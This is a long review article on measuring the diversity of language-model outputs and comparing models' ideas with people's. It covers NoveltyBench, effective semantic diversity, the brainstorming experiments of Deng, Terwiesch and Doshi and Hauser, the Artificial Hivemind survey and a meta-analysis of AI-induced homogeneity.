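If the four products all have a quality of 5 and come in the order sewing kit, repair kit, mug, lamp, their utility is 3.6. If the repair kit comes last, the utility is 4.1, because fewer users get as far as the product that repeats the sewing kit. Four different products would score 5. Models rank differently by utility than by number of distinct answers. Llama-3.2-1B gave the most distinct answers of 20 models, 6.74 out of ten, but had a lower utility than GPT-4o, which gave 2.88.

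Liu and colleagues ignore the order of the answers. They add up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divide by the highest total that a set of that size could reach. On prompts from real users, the model with the best average gave 42.6 distinct answers out of 50. It scored only 23.8%, because those answers had an average quality of 2.9.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, showed how much the choice of diversity measure can change a comparison of base and post-trained models. To avoid relying on one language model to judge another, they started with computer programs. They took 108 programming problems and removed the goal from each, leaving only a description of the input, an example of it and the name of the function. A model could then write any function that accepted that input. Each model wrote 32 programs per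 problem.

A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned identical results on every input, even if their code differed. The score, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

Models tuned on human preferences were 2.29 standard deviations less diverse than their base models when diversity was measured with embeddings of the code, but 1.29 standard deviations more diverse when it was measured by effective semantic diversity. Preference tuning here includes reinforcement learning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

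The two results are compatible because the base models wrote many programs that failed. When Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than models trained just on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). But the preference-tuned models produced so many more valid programs that they still wrote more distinct ones per 32 attempts. Someone who can easily discard failures and keep sampling might reach a different conclusion.

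Stories have no test inputs, so for 100 creative writing prompts the researchers did use a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the judge. It rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories. The effective diversity of a pair is

quality of story 1 × quality of story 2 × (1 − similarity),

with all ratings between 0 and 1. The scores below are averages, multiplied by 100, for Meta's Llama 3.1 and for Tulu 3, a post-trained version of it, when the prompt contained no examples:

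| Model | Quality | Difference, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, base model | 32 | 70 | 10 |
| 8B, after reinforcement learning | 91 | 25 | 19 |
| 70B, base model | 56 | 60 | 18 |
| 70B, after supervised fine-tuning | 68 | 57 | 23 |
| 70B, after reinforcement learning | 92 | 21 | 16 |

8B and 70B are the sizes of the models, in billions of parameters. The smaller base model's stories were nearly three times as different from each other as those of its post-trained version, but had about half the effective diversity. The larger base model still had slightly higher effective diversity than its version trained with reinforcement learning, though the version trained with supervised fine-tuning scored higher than both. With two example stories in the prompt, the reinforcement learning version scored 19 and the large base model scored 10.

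Much of the reversal comes from the formula, which multiplies the two stories' quality scores by how much the stories differ. Two completely different stories with a quality of 0.5 each score 0.25 as a pair, and so do two perfect stories that are three-quarters the same. A reader looking for a rough but unusual premise to develop might well prefer the first pair. Effective diversity is therefore useful for measuring usable output from a fixed number of attempts, but it is weak evidence of whether post-training removed ideas that the base model could express.

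### Agreement with human judgment

Most tests of these measures build on a framework from Tevet and Berant's *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020). Each test starts with sets of texts whose diversity the experimenter has controlled, for example by varying the sampling temperature, and checks how well a measure recovers that diversity. But Tevet and Berant found that settings like temperature mostly change the form of a text rather than its meaning, so a measure can do well on tests that use them by counting words.

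Tevet and Berant's data set McDiv instead has 6,000 sets of texts, each with either low or high diversity of content. From these, they selected 3,000 in which counts of distinct n-grams are about the same for both groups. By design, measures based on n-grams can't tell the groups apart in this subset. Measures based on neural networks also do worse on it than on the full data, so part of their success on ordinary texts seems to come from differences in wording.

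The harder subset is also flawed. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that its low-diversity sets are paraphrases of specific, dramatic endings, which are less predictable to a language model than typical high-diversity continuations. This is a problem for any measure built on a model's probabilities, including the one the paper proposes, which was 3.7% to 21.0% less accurate than sentence embeddings at telling low-diversity sets from high-diversity ones.

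Human ratings are also imperfect, because people tend to confuse variety with quality. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories for 30 prompts. One of the three training methods did relatively worse on diversity with these raters than with the automatic measure, perhaps because weak stories made the sets seem less varied. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) used ratings from a language model partly for this reason. They found that measures of word overlap gave high diversity scores even to randomly generated sentences.

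Sorting by meaning does not always agree with people better than embeddings do. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) compares several measures with human labels that took the type of task into account. The figures are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and equal 1 when two rankings are identical:

| Measure | All tasks | Range across seven types of task |
|---|---|---|
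| Embeddings | 0.80 | 0.43 to 0.82 |
| Vocabulary | 0.64 | 0.25 to 0.70 |
| NoveltyBench classes | 0.59 | 0.13 to 0.73 |
| Compression | 0.26 | 0.06 to 0.73 |

(The compression measure is based on how well software can compress the texts.) NoveltyBench applies one definition of equivalence to every task, which may explain why its agreement with people varies so much. The figure of 0.80 for embeddings is higher than the figure for six of the seven types of task, so some of it probably comes from differences between the types. A researcher who compares two models on the same task cannot count on agreement that high.

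*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) offers a more direct test for creative ideas. Three people sorted batches of ideas into clusters, and their cluster counts had an average pairwise correlation of 0.81. The study's own measure and the Vendi score matched the human ranking of the batches equally well, while a count of distinct word pairs had a correlation of only 0.39 with it. The test used only ten batches, so it could not detect small differences between measures.

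People also ignore some similarities between texts that software counts. In *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025), three people compared data sets in pairs. When many texts began the same way, they ignored the opening and judged the rest. The automatic measure included the opening, and its results matched their judgments less closely.

Researchers can ask a language model directly which of two sets of responses is more diverse. The evidence for this shortcut is limited. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports that a language model's judgments matched people's on most prompts, but the study was small and compared only two models.

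### Who draws the classes, and how finely

Deng and colleagues made the 28 fitness categories by revising, by hand, a list of themes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model had first given the ideas free-form labels (49 areas of fitness, 106 needs and 37 forms) and then condensed those labels into 21 themes. The researchers split balance from flexibility, merged guidance with progress tracking because many products fitted both, and added themes for ideas that had none.

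Each of these decisions affects the score. Merging two needs, for instance, lowers the count for any group that used both. The measure also misses differences that the labels don't record. The birdwatcher's hiking app would probably get the same labels as any other app that makes cardio fun, so the birdwatching wouldn't affect the score.

GPT-4o assigned the final labels, including those for its own ideas. As a check, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label the ideas again. The two models agreed on 76.9% of labels. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.704, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't show that people would agree with either model's labels.

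Each idea has three labels, so if disagreements were independent, both models would give the same three labels to only about 45% of ideas. This disagreement makes counts of distinct combinations noisy. People's ideas covered 208 combinations with GPT-4o's labels and 224 with Gemini's, while GPT-4o's ideas covered 89 and 90. The gap between people and GPT-4o is far too large to be explained by the choice of labeller, but a difference of 10 or 15 combinations between two prompts could easily be noise.

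How finely the ideas are classified has a larger effect. In the same full sets of 990 ideas, people covered all 28 categories and GPT-4o covered 23, which makes people about 1.2 times as diverse, but they were 2.3 times as diverse when counted by combinations. Once a set covers every coarse category, more variety cannot raise its score. With very fine classes, nearly every idea becomes a class of its own. It is sensible to repeat the analysis with coarser and finer classes to check whether the ranking changes.

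The share of distinct answers falls as a sample grows, as does the share of unique ideas. Shypula and colleagues therefore compared models with different numbers of valid programs by the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ in meaning.

### Choosing a measure

| Measure | What it counts | What can fool it | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram diversity, ROUGE-L | Repeated words and phrases | Synonyms, text length, random words | Finding copied text and stock phrases |
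| Mean cosine similarity | Average closeness of embeddings | Shared style, clusters hidden by the average | Quick comparisons with one embedding model |
| Share of unique ideas | Ideas without a close match | Choice of threshold, size of the set | Removing repeats from a list |
| Vendi score | Effective number, from all similarities | Random noise, high similarity between unrelated ideas | Comparing clustered sets of equal size |
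| Fixed categories | Categories or combinations covered | Coarse categories, labelling errors | Many idea sets on one topic |
| Equivalence classes | Answers that differ in meaning or in value to a user | Classifier errors, one definition for all tasks | Open questions without a fixed list of answers |
| Entropy of classes | Effective number of equally common classes | Small samples, badly drawn classes | Cases where a few answers dominate |
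| Coverage | Share of a known list that appears | Answers that almost never appear, spelling | Questions with a complete list of answers |
| Quality-adjusted diversity | Distinct answers, weighted by quality | A biased judge, the weight given to quality | Choosing a model or prompt for practical work |

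## Experiments comparing the ideas of models and people

A diversity score is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers usually compare a model's score with the score for people's ideas. But a hundred human ideas can come from one person or from a hundred people, and a hundred model ideas can come from one session or from many. The early experiments compared ideas from single sessions with ideas from a whole class of students.

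### One list against a class

In *Ideas Are Dimes a Dozen*, Girotra, Meincke and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the college-product task that MBA students at the Wharton School had already done. Meincke and colleagues later reported a mean cosine similarity of 0.415 for those GPT-4 ideas, or 0.428 when the prompt included good ideas from earlier students. They also compared lists from their own prompts with the Wharton students' ideas. Lists from their base prompt had a mean similarity of 0.377, compared with 0.243 for the students' ideas.

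For comparison, the heated mug and the desk lamp, which are different products, have a similarity of 0.36, so the average pair of ideas in a GPT-4 list was far from being a repeat.

The comparison was also unequal. Each GPT-4 list came from one session, so the figure of 0.377 measures diversity within a session. The students' figure of 0.243 measures diversity across people, because their pool combined the ideas of many people working alone. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that pooling favours the students, and doubt that any one person or brainstorming team could have produced such a varied set.

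A fair comparison sets a single session against a single person, or many sessions against many people. Terwiesch and colleagues made the second kind of comparison with GPT-4o, asking for one idea in each fresh session. Diversity, measured as 1 minus the mean similarity, was 0.452 for these ideas, 0.679 for ideas drawn at random from 20 of GPT-4o's lists of 100 ideas, and 0.773 for the students' ideas. Pooling adds much less diversity for a model that opens nearly every session in the same way than for people, who start from different places.

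### Ninety-nine people and ninety-nine sessions

Deng and colleagues used one set of ideas for both comparisons. They recruited 121 people through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online research, and recorded how long each person spent on other screens. They excluded anyone who was away for more than 10% of the session, because that person might have been consulting a chatbot. This left 99 people.

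People and GPT-4o both gave their ten fitness ideas turn by turn, with their earlier ideas in view.

The people's 990 ideas covered 208 combinations of category labels, against 89 for GPT-4o's. The gap also appears in the averages for random groups of ten people or ten sessions:

| | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| **All 100 ideas** | | |
| Categories covered, out of 28 | 26.34 | 18.76 |
| Combinations covered, out of a possible 100 | 59.22 | 39.54 |
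| Mean distance between ideas, out of 3 | 2.40 | 2.05 |
| **The ten first ideas** | | |
| Categories covered, out of 28 | 14.29 | 8.71 |
| Combinations covered, out of a possible 10 | 8.99 | 5.98 |
| Mean distance between ideas, out of 3 | 2.39 | 1.55 |

People's first ideas were about as far apart as all their ideas (2.39 versus 2.40). GPT-4o's first ideas were much closer together across sessions than its later ones. On this measure, the gap between people and the model was 0.84 for first ideas and 0.35 for all ideas.

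Within a session, people and GPT-4o added new categories at almost the same rate, 1.020 and 1.023 per idea, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.90). These rates are the average slopes of straight lines fitted to the running count of categories. By this measure, a single GPT-4o session explores as broadly as a single person, and the model falls behind only when the outputs of several sessions are combined.

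Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with two newer models, Google's gemini-3.1-pro-preview and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. The slopes make it possible to estimate how many categories ten ideas from one session cover. The first idea always covers three, and each of the other nine adds the average number of new ones. The right-hand column of this table uses that estimate:

| | Categories in the first ideas of ten people or sessions | Categories in ten ideas from one person or session |
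|---|---|---|
| People | 14.3 | about 12 |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | about 12 |
| gemini-3.1-pro-preview | 9.1 | about 11 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 4.2 | about 12 |

Ten strangers give a more varied set of ideas than one person does, but ten fresh sessions with a model give a less varied set than one session. With gpt-5.6-sol, the difference is nearly threefold. A user who keeps opening new chats with the same prompt to get different ideas will mostly see the same first idea again.

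People's first ideas covered 5.6 more categories than GPT-4o's and 10.1 more than gpt-5.6-sol's. Deng and colleagues conclude that the problem is growing as models advance, and suggest that developers' emphasis on reliability and following instructions may be the reason. The evidence for this trend is weak, because the Gemini model is also much newer than GPT-4o, but its first ideas were slightly more varied. Within a session, however, it did worse than people, with a slope of 0.895.

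### Fixation

Deng and colleagues attribute the low slopes to fixation, the tendency to stick to familiar solutions and earlier ideas. In people, it happens mainly because recalling some items from a set makes the others harder to recall, and because people borrow from examples without realising it. They cite experiments in which product developers who had seen existing products proposed fewer and less novel ideas. In another experiment, participants borrowed from examples even after being told not to.

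Expertise can make people's ideas less varied. Experts have settled ways of thinking about their field, which makes them less flexible than novices, and people whose past ideas succeeded tend to reuse features of those ideas.

A slope of 1.02 is far below the maximum of 3, which nobody could sustain for ten ideas because the categories run out. Picking all three labels at random for each idea would give a slope of about 1.8, and people and GPT-4o were both well below that too.

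Still, a low slope does not prove that early ideas make later ones more similar to them. Someone who likes apps and wearables will keep proposing them, whatever came first. For the models, the table above shows that ten first ideas from separate sessions, which cannot influence each other, cover fewer categories than ten ideas from one session. So on balance, having the earlier ideas in view makes the models' later ideas more varied. Early ideas may well also draw later ones towards them, but this effect is weaker than the models' tendency to avoid repetition.

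Researchers can't run the same test on people, because a person asked again for a first idea would remember the previous one. But Deng and colleagues tested whether people can overcome fixation when asked to. They adapted draft-and-revise prompting, which had raised GPT-4o's slope, for people. Participants wrote ten short summaries on one page and then revised them. After exclusions, 83 people remained.

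It made almost no difference. The slope was 1.035, compared with 1.020 for people who typed their ideas one at a time. The revised ideas covered 184 combinations, while those of the first 83 people in the original group covered 196. Deng and colleagues compare this result to the white bear experiment, in which people told not to think of a white bear thought of it more.

However, the model and the people received different instructions. The model had to make its ideas bolder and more distinct from one another, while people had to make each idea as different as possible from its first version. A person could follow those instructions without adding any variety, for example by changing a jump rope into a yoga mat and a yoga mat into a jump rope. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the claim that models can overcome fixation on request and people cannot.

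### Knowledge partitioning

Deng and colleagues attribute the gap in first ideas to the way a model blends many people's knowledge. Each person holds only a small and unusual sample of that knowledge, a division the researchers call knowledge partitioning. This division is also why firms run innovation contests with many entrants.

First ideas are a sensible test of this account because nothing earlier in the session can have influenced them. The account also predicts that cues pointing to different parts of the model's knowledge should restore variety. When Deng and colleagues gave each GPT-4o session a different ordinary persona, the first ideas became about as varied as people's.

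The experiment does not show whether all of the human variety was valuable, because Deng and colleagues did not rate the quality of the ideas. One of the human ideas they quote is to eat plenty of fruit every day, which is sound advice but not a fitness product. People answering an online survey may give more careless or off-topic answers than GPT-4o does, and these raise a diversity score just as original answers do.

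### Variety and quality in the same ideas

Terwiesch and colleagues compared product ideas from people and GPT-4. The human ideas came from a 2021 innovation contest, held before chatbots were in common use, in which 50 MBA students proposed several hundred products for college students. The researchers picked 200 of these at random. GPT-4 wrote 100 ideas, ten at a time, from the same instructions as the students, and another 100 when given six ideas that earlier students had liked.

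About 20 college-age Americans then rated each idea. One panel said how likely they were to buy the product, and another said how novel it seemed. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100%.

| | Students | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, six examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean intent to buy | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the 40 best by intent to buy | 5 | 15 | 20 |
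| Mean novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0.221 | 0.414 | 0.428 |

The similarity figures for GPT-4 are almost the same as those from 2023, and the model's ideas date from May of that year. The human ideas in the early comparisons also came from Wharton MBA students. These results are therefore better read as a single body of evidence about one task than as several independent confirmations.

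The researchers had a model rewrite the students' ideas in GPT-4's style. Intent to buy rose by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, so GPT-4's advantage in quality did not come from more persuasive writing.

On this task, the kinds of product that GPT-4 rarely proposed were mostly weaker ones. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy it. When the researchers split the ideas at the median for both intent to buy and novelty, students and GPT-4 had the same number in the top half on both. GPT-4 had more ideas that were appealing but familiar, and students had more that were novel but unappealing. Intent to buy may somewhat understate the value of unfamiliar products, because people can find it hard to imagine wanting them.

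A firm can also ask the model for many more ideas than people could supply. To test whether a larger pool of GPT-4o ideas comes closer to the students' ideas, Terwiesch and colleagues found the closest match in the pool for each of the 200 student ideas. With 100 ideas in the pool, the average distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between a student idea and its closest match was 0.546. With 1,000 ideas it was 0.478 and still falling. The largest of these 200 distances fell from 0.762 to 0.711.

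They describe this as approaching human-level coverage, which seems generous. A distance of 0.478 is a similarity of 0.522. On the same embedding model, the wristband charger and the storage belt have a similarity of 0.55, and Meincke and colleagues call that pair "not too similar". Differences in writing style somewhat lower the similarity between human and model texts, but after 1,000 attempts GPT-4o still had not produced a close equivalent of the typical student idea.

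### The same gap in other experiments

Terwiesch and colleagues reanalyzed data from three earlier experiments to find out whether the gap was limited to college products. Boussioux and colleagues collected ideas for businesses that reuse or regenerate materials, with one contest for problems and another for solutions. Hubert and colleagues asked 151 American adults and GPT-4 to think through the consequences of imaginary events. Stevenson and colleagues asked 42 Dutch students and GPT-3 for new uses for everyday objects.

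| Task | People, mean similarity | Model, mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| College products | 0.221 | 0.414 to 0.428 |
| Reuse businesses, problems | 0.254 | 0.448 to 0.642 |
| Reuse businesses, solutions | 0.382 | 0.559 to 0.678 |
| Consequences | 0.112 | 0.270 |
| Uses for objects | 0.172 | 0.190 |

The model's ideas were more alike than the people's in every row, and two other distance measures gave the same result in all 32 comparisons. The gap was 0.38 standard deviations for uses of objects and up to 5.5 for the business problems. Terwiesch and colleagues suspect that the task explains the difference, since the gap was largest for complex, open-ended problems. But the models also differed, and the gap was smallest for GPT-3, the oldest of them.

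The business ideas provide a second test of fresh sessions. In some conditions the researchers ran the same prompt many times independently, and in others a person stayed in one session and asked for something different each time. Independent runs gave more similar ideas in all six pairs of conditions (for example, 0.582 against 0.465 for problems with a plain prompt). This agrees with the GPT-4o results for college products and fitness ideas.

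### Four thousand research ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025) encountered the problem on a larger scale in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*. They tested whether a model could match experts at proposing research projects on language models. They planned to generate far more ideas than they needed and keep the best, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas for each of seven topics. The prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction not to repeat them.

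The researchers then discarded every idea with a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more to another, which left only about 200 of the 4,000 (5%). New ideas became rarer as the pool grew, until generating more added almost none. Putting these numbers into Kornish and Ulrich's equation gives a total stock of about 200 ideas, so the model had practically run out.

When GPT-4 generated about 1,200 ideas for college products, 86% were unique and the estimated stock of ideas was 3,700. The two results are hard to compare because Si and colleagues used a different embedding model, with which a threshold of 0.8 may be easier to reach, and because a research topic is narrower than the whole market for student products. There is also no human figure to compare with the 5%, since the 49 experts in the study wrote one idea each rather than 4,000.

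Despite the repetition, expert reviewers who did not know the source of each idea rated the model's selected ideas as more novel than the experts'. A reviewer who reads a few proposals judges each one against the existing literature and cannot tell that the model wrote many similar ones.

### When people write with a chatbot

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the prompt that began each session. Ordinary users word their requests in different ways, ignore some suggestions and rewrite others, so differences between users might make the final ideas more varied.

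In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for young readers on a randomly assigned topic. One group worked alone, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five such ideas. Of those who could request ideas, 88% did so at least once. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help.

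Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4%, and access to five raised them by 8.1%. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a word test of creativity. With up to five ideas, these writers caught up with the high scorers, whose ratings hardly changed.

But the stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured each story's similarity to the centroid of the other stories in its group, on a scale of 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points for writers with access to one idea and by 0.72 for those with access to five. Scores in the group without help spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases were 10.7% and 8.9% of that range.

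For comparison, Deng and colleagues applied the same formula, with an embedding model from the same company, to fitness ideas, and found that replacing people entirely with GPT-4o changed the score by 4.5 points. The tasks are too different to give an exact ratio between the two effects, but people who take a starting idea from the model and write the rest themselves seem to keep most of their variety.

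The stories also show how the remaining loss of diversity arises. Stories by writers with access to GPT-4 were about 5% more similar to the model's idea than unaided writers' stories were to a randomly chosen idea from the model on the same topic. This is ordinary human fixation on an example. People who find their own examples fixate on different ones, but a chatbot gives thousands of people similar examples, so their ideas become more alike.

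Doshi and Hauser liken this to a social dilemma. Each writer does better with the model's help and so has no reason to refuse it, but readers get a less varied set of stories.

### A toy made from a brick and a fan

Other tasks have produced much stronger clustering. Lee and Chung (2024) asked people to think of gifts, design toys from household objects and find new uses for things, with or without ChatGPT, and found that ChatGPT made the ideas more creative. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed the data in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*. The data are well suited to measuring diversity across people because each participant submitted only one idea.

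One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, an announcement from the authors' research centre, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with others. Nine people independently gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Penn Today, the university's news site, reports that all of the ideas from people working alone were unique, compared with 6% of those from ChatGPT users. It adds that the ChatGPT users' answers often used strikingly similar language.

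The similar language suggests that many participants submitted ChatGPT's answer nearly unchanged. If so, the experiment was close to a test of ChatGPT's first suggestions alone. Doshi and Hauser's writers received only a three-sentence starting point and had to write the story themselves, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

Lee and Chung published a reply in 2025. Terwiesch and colleagues cite it in their later study and accept that the original tasks were everyday ones, designed to assess the creativity of individuals rather than the diversity of a group. This limits what the data can show about product development in a firm, but it does not reduce the overlap.

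Terwiesch also warned, in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, that anyone who uses ChatGPT as their only creative adviser will soon run out of ideas. The reanalysis cannot establish this, because it compared single ideas from many people and did not follow one person over a long session.

### Nineteen studies together

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined the results of 19 studies that compared people using AI with people working without it. The studies yielded 61 measurements in all. Because several often came from the same study, the researchers used a three-level analysis, which separates differences between studies from differences within them.

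On average, AI use made people's work more alike. A conference paper on the same review, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of d = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If individual scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen piece made with AI would be closer to its group than one made without it about 59% of the time. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, did not explain the effect.

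A third of a standard deviation is slightly less than the smallest gap that Terwiesch and colleagues found between people and models working alone, and far less than the largest. So people's prompts, choices and revisions seem to undo much of the clustering. The comparison is rough because the studies scored different things. The average also combines tasks with very different results.

Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that De Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the studies into four types of task. The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker for open exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip, and the review found no clear differences among these exercises, writing and visual art. The toy made from a brick and a fan fits this pattern, since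 the task fixes the materials and leaves little room for a user to steer ChatGPT toward different ideas.

The review also covered evidence from outside the laboratory, such as essays and artworks published before and after AI tools became common. Diversity fell slightly there too, but these comparisons can't rule out other causes, such as new fashions or a change in who was publishing.

A few of the studies gave participants another creative task after they had stopped using AI, and their ideas were still more alike than those of people who had never used it. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat this finding as preliminary because so few studies tested it. If it holds up, the lost variety would not return as soon as people stopped using AI, and experiments that test the same people first with AI and then without it would underestimate how much AI reduces variety.

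### A chatbot or another person

Most of these experiments compare people working with a chatbot to people working alone. In practice, the alternative to a chatbot is often a colleague, whose suggestions may also cause fixation.

*Creative or Uncreative Partner* reports a preregistered experiment comparing 68 pairs of people with 72 pairs of a person and GPT-4o. The pairs listed uses for objects and wrote short stories, and the partners took turns answering first. The apparent creative advantage of pairs with GPT-4o came mainly from the length of the model's answers. People paired with GPT-4o gave less creative responses than people paired with another person. Human pairs also worked together better as the session went on.

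Working with GPT-4o did not, however, make the ideas more varied than working with a person did, and the result does not show whether it made them less varied. Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues (2026), in *Two-player Alternate Uses Test*, have since built a controlled two-player version of the object task, which lets researchers compare human pairs with human-AI pairs under the same rules. They point out that controlled research on AI and ideas has typically compared agents working independently.

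## Surveys of many models on the same open questions

Switching to another model helps a user find new ideas only if models differ in the answers they give most often. Experiments on a single model cannot test this, so several groups have given many models the same open-ended prompts.

### Real requests, 25 models

For the best-known survey, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. They selected 37,426 short English requests to GPT-4, had GPT-4o judge whether each allowed one valid answer or several, and revised the ambiguous ones. The result was Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,070 open-ended requests. About 58% asked for creative content and 15% for brainstorming, and a request could fall into more than one category.

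The main test used 100 of these requests, all of which people had confirmed were open-ended. More than 70 models each answered every request 50 times, and the main results cover 25 of them. Because this is repeated sampling, a single model's scores measure across-session diversity.

When a model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different developers, scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a range of iPhone cases shared whole phrases. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, which is less surprising because they share a developer.

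Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average. If each model's answers resembled only its own, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models, so the average of eight falls some way short of showing that the models are interchangeable.

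### Time is a river

One request in the survey was for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the 1,250 answers in two dimensions and saw two groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues obtained 2,150 answers to this request from 43 of the surveyed models and had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the answers, thieves in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%. The metaphors other than rivers were all rare, and none formed a second cluster of any size. A two-dimensional map of the answers can easily mislead, because in the researchers' own data from 15 mostly newer models, such a map captured only 25% to 41% of the variation.

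The newer models used the river metaphor in 80.5% of their answers. Much of their variety came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85% used the river, and the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so results for it make models look more repetitive than they usually are.

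Their more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues used too low a baseline by comparing their scores with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. In the original survey, 61% of pairs did, even under a sampling method meant to add variety. The surveyed answers were therefore more similar than answers that express different ideas, but the gap is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

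Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be. People might also often compare time to a river, a comparison at least as old as Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online participants, but did not use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared models' answers with people's and found that the models' answers clustered more tightly in every language tested, although the human answers came from only about three authors. The average similarity was 0.857 for answers from the same model and 0.750 for answers from different models. Asking a different model therefore adds more variety than asking the same one again, but less than asking another person.

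### Models against a crowd

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people recruited online. One test asks for creative uses for an object such as a fork. Another gives a starting word and asks for the next word that comes to mind, then the next, in a chain of up to 20 words. The third asks for ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

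For the main comparison they kept seven models, each from a different developer. They scored how original each response was on its own, then measured the distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the responses of different models, or of different people:

| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
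| Chains of words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models did about as well as people, but their answers as a group were much more alike than people's, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. Part of the gap on the object test reflects the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the gap halved but was still large, with distances of 0.708 for the models and 0.850 for people. The study has since appeared in PNAS Nexus as *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026).

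For NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues used a smaller and less varied group of people, eight of the researchers from a single institution, who answered 100 of the prompts. Their answers were still more varied than those of most of the models. Asked to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, they came up with Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. Five samples from GPT-4o gave Silver Mist, Silvermist twice, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist.

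### Larger models

NoveltyBench covers 20 models. The table ranks some of them by distinct answers and adds their quality-adjusted utility:

| Model | Distinct answers, out of 10 | Utility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
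| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.85 | 2.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Within a family, larger models mostly gave fewer distinct answers. Weak answers explain some of the smaller models' extra variety, as with the smallest Llama, but not all of it, because Gemma 2 2B (a small model from Google) had the highest utility of all 20 models. In one exception, the Llama with 405 billion parameters gave more distinct answers than the one with 70 billion, though the two also come from different releases.

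### Fresh sessions and lists

These rankings come from repeated sampling, and they can change when a model has its earlier answers in context. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro for a different answer each time within one session, all three roughly matched the variety of the eight researchers' answers. A low rank in the table is therefore a poor guide to how varied a single long list from that model would be.

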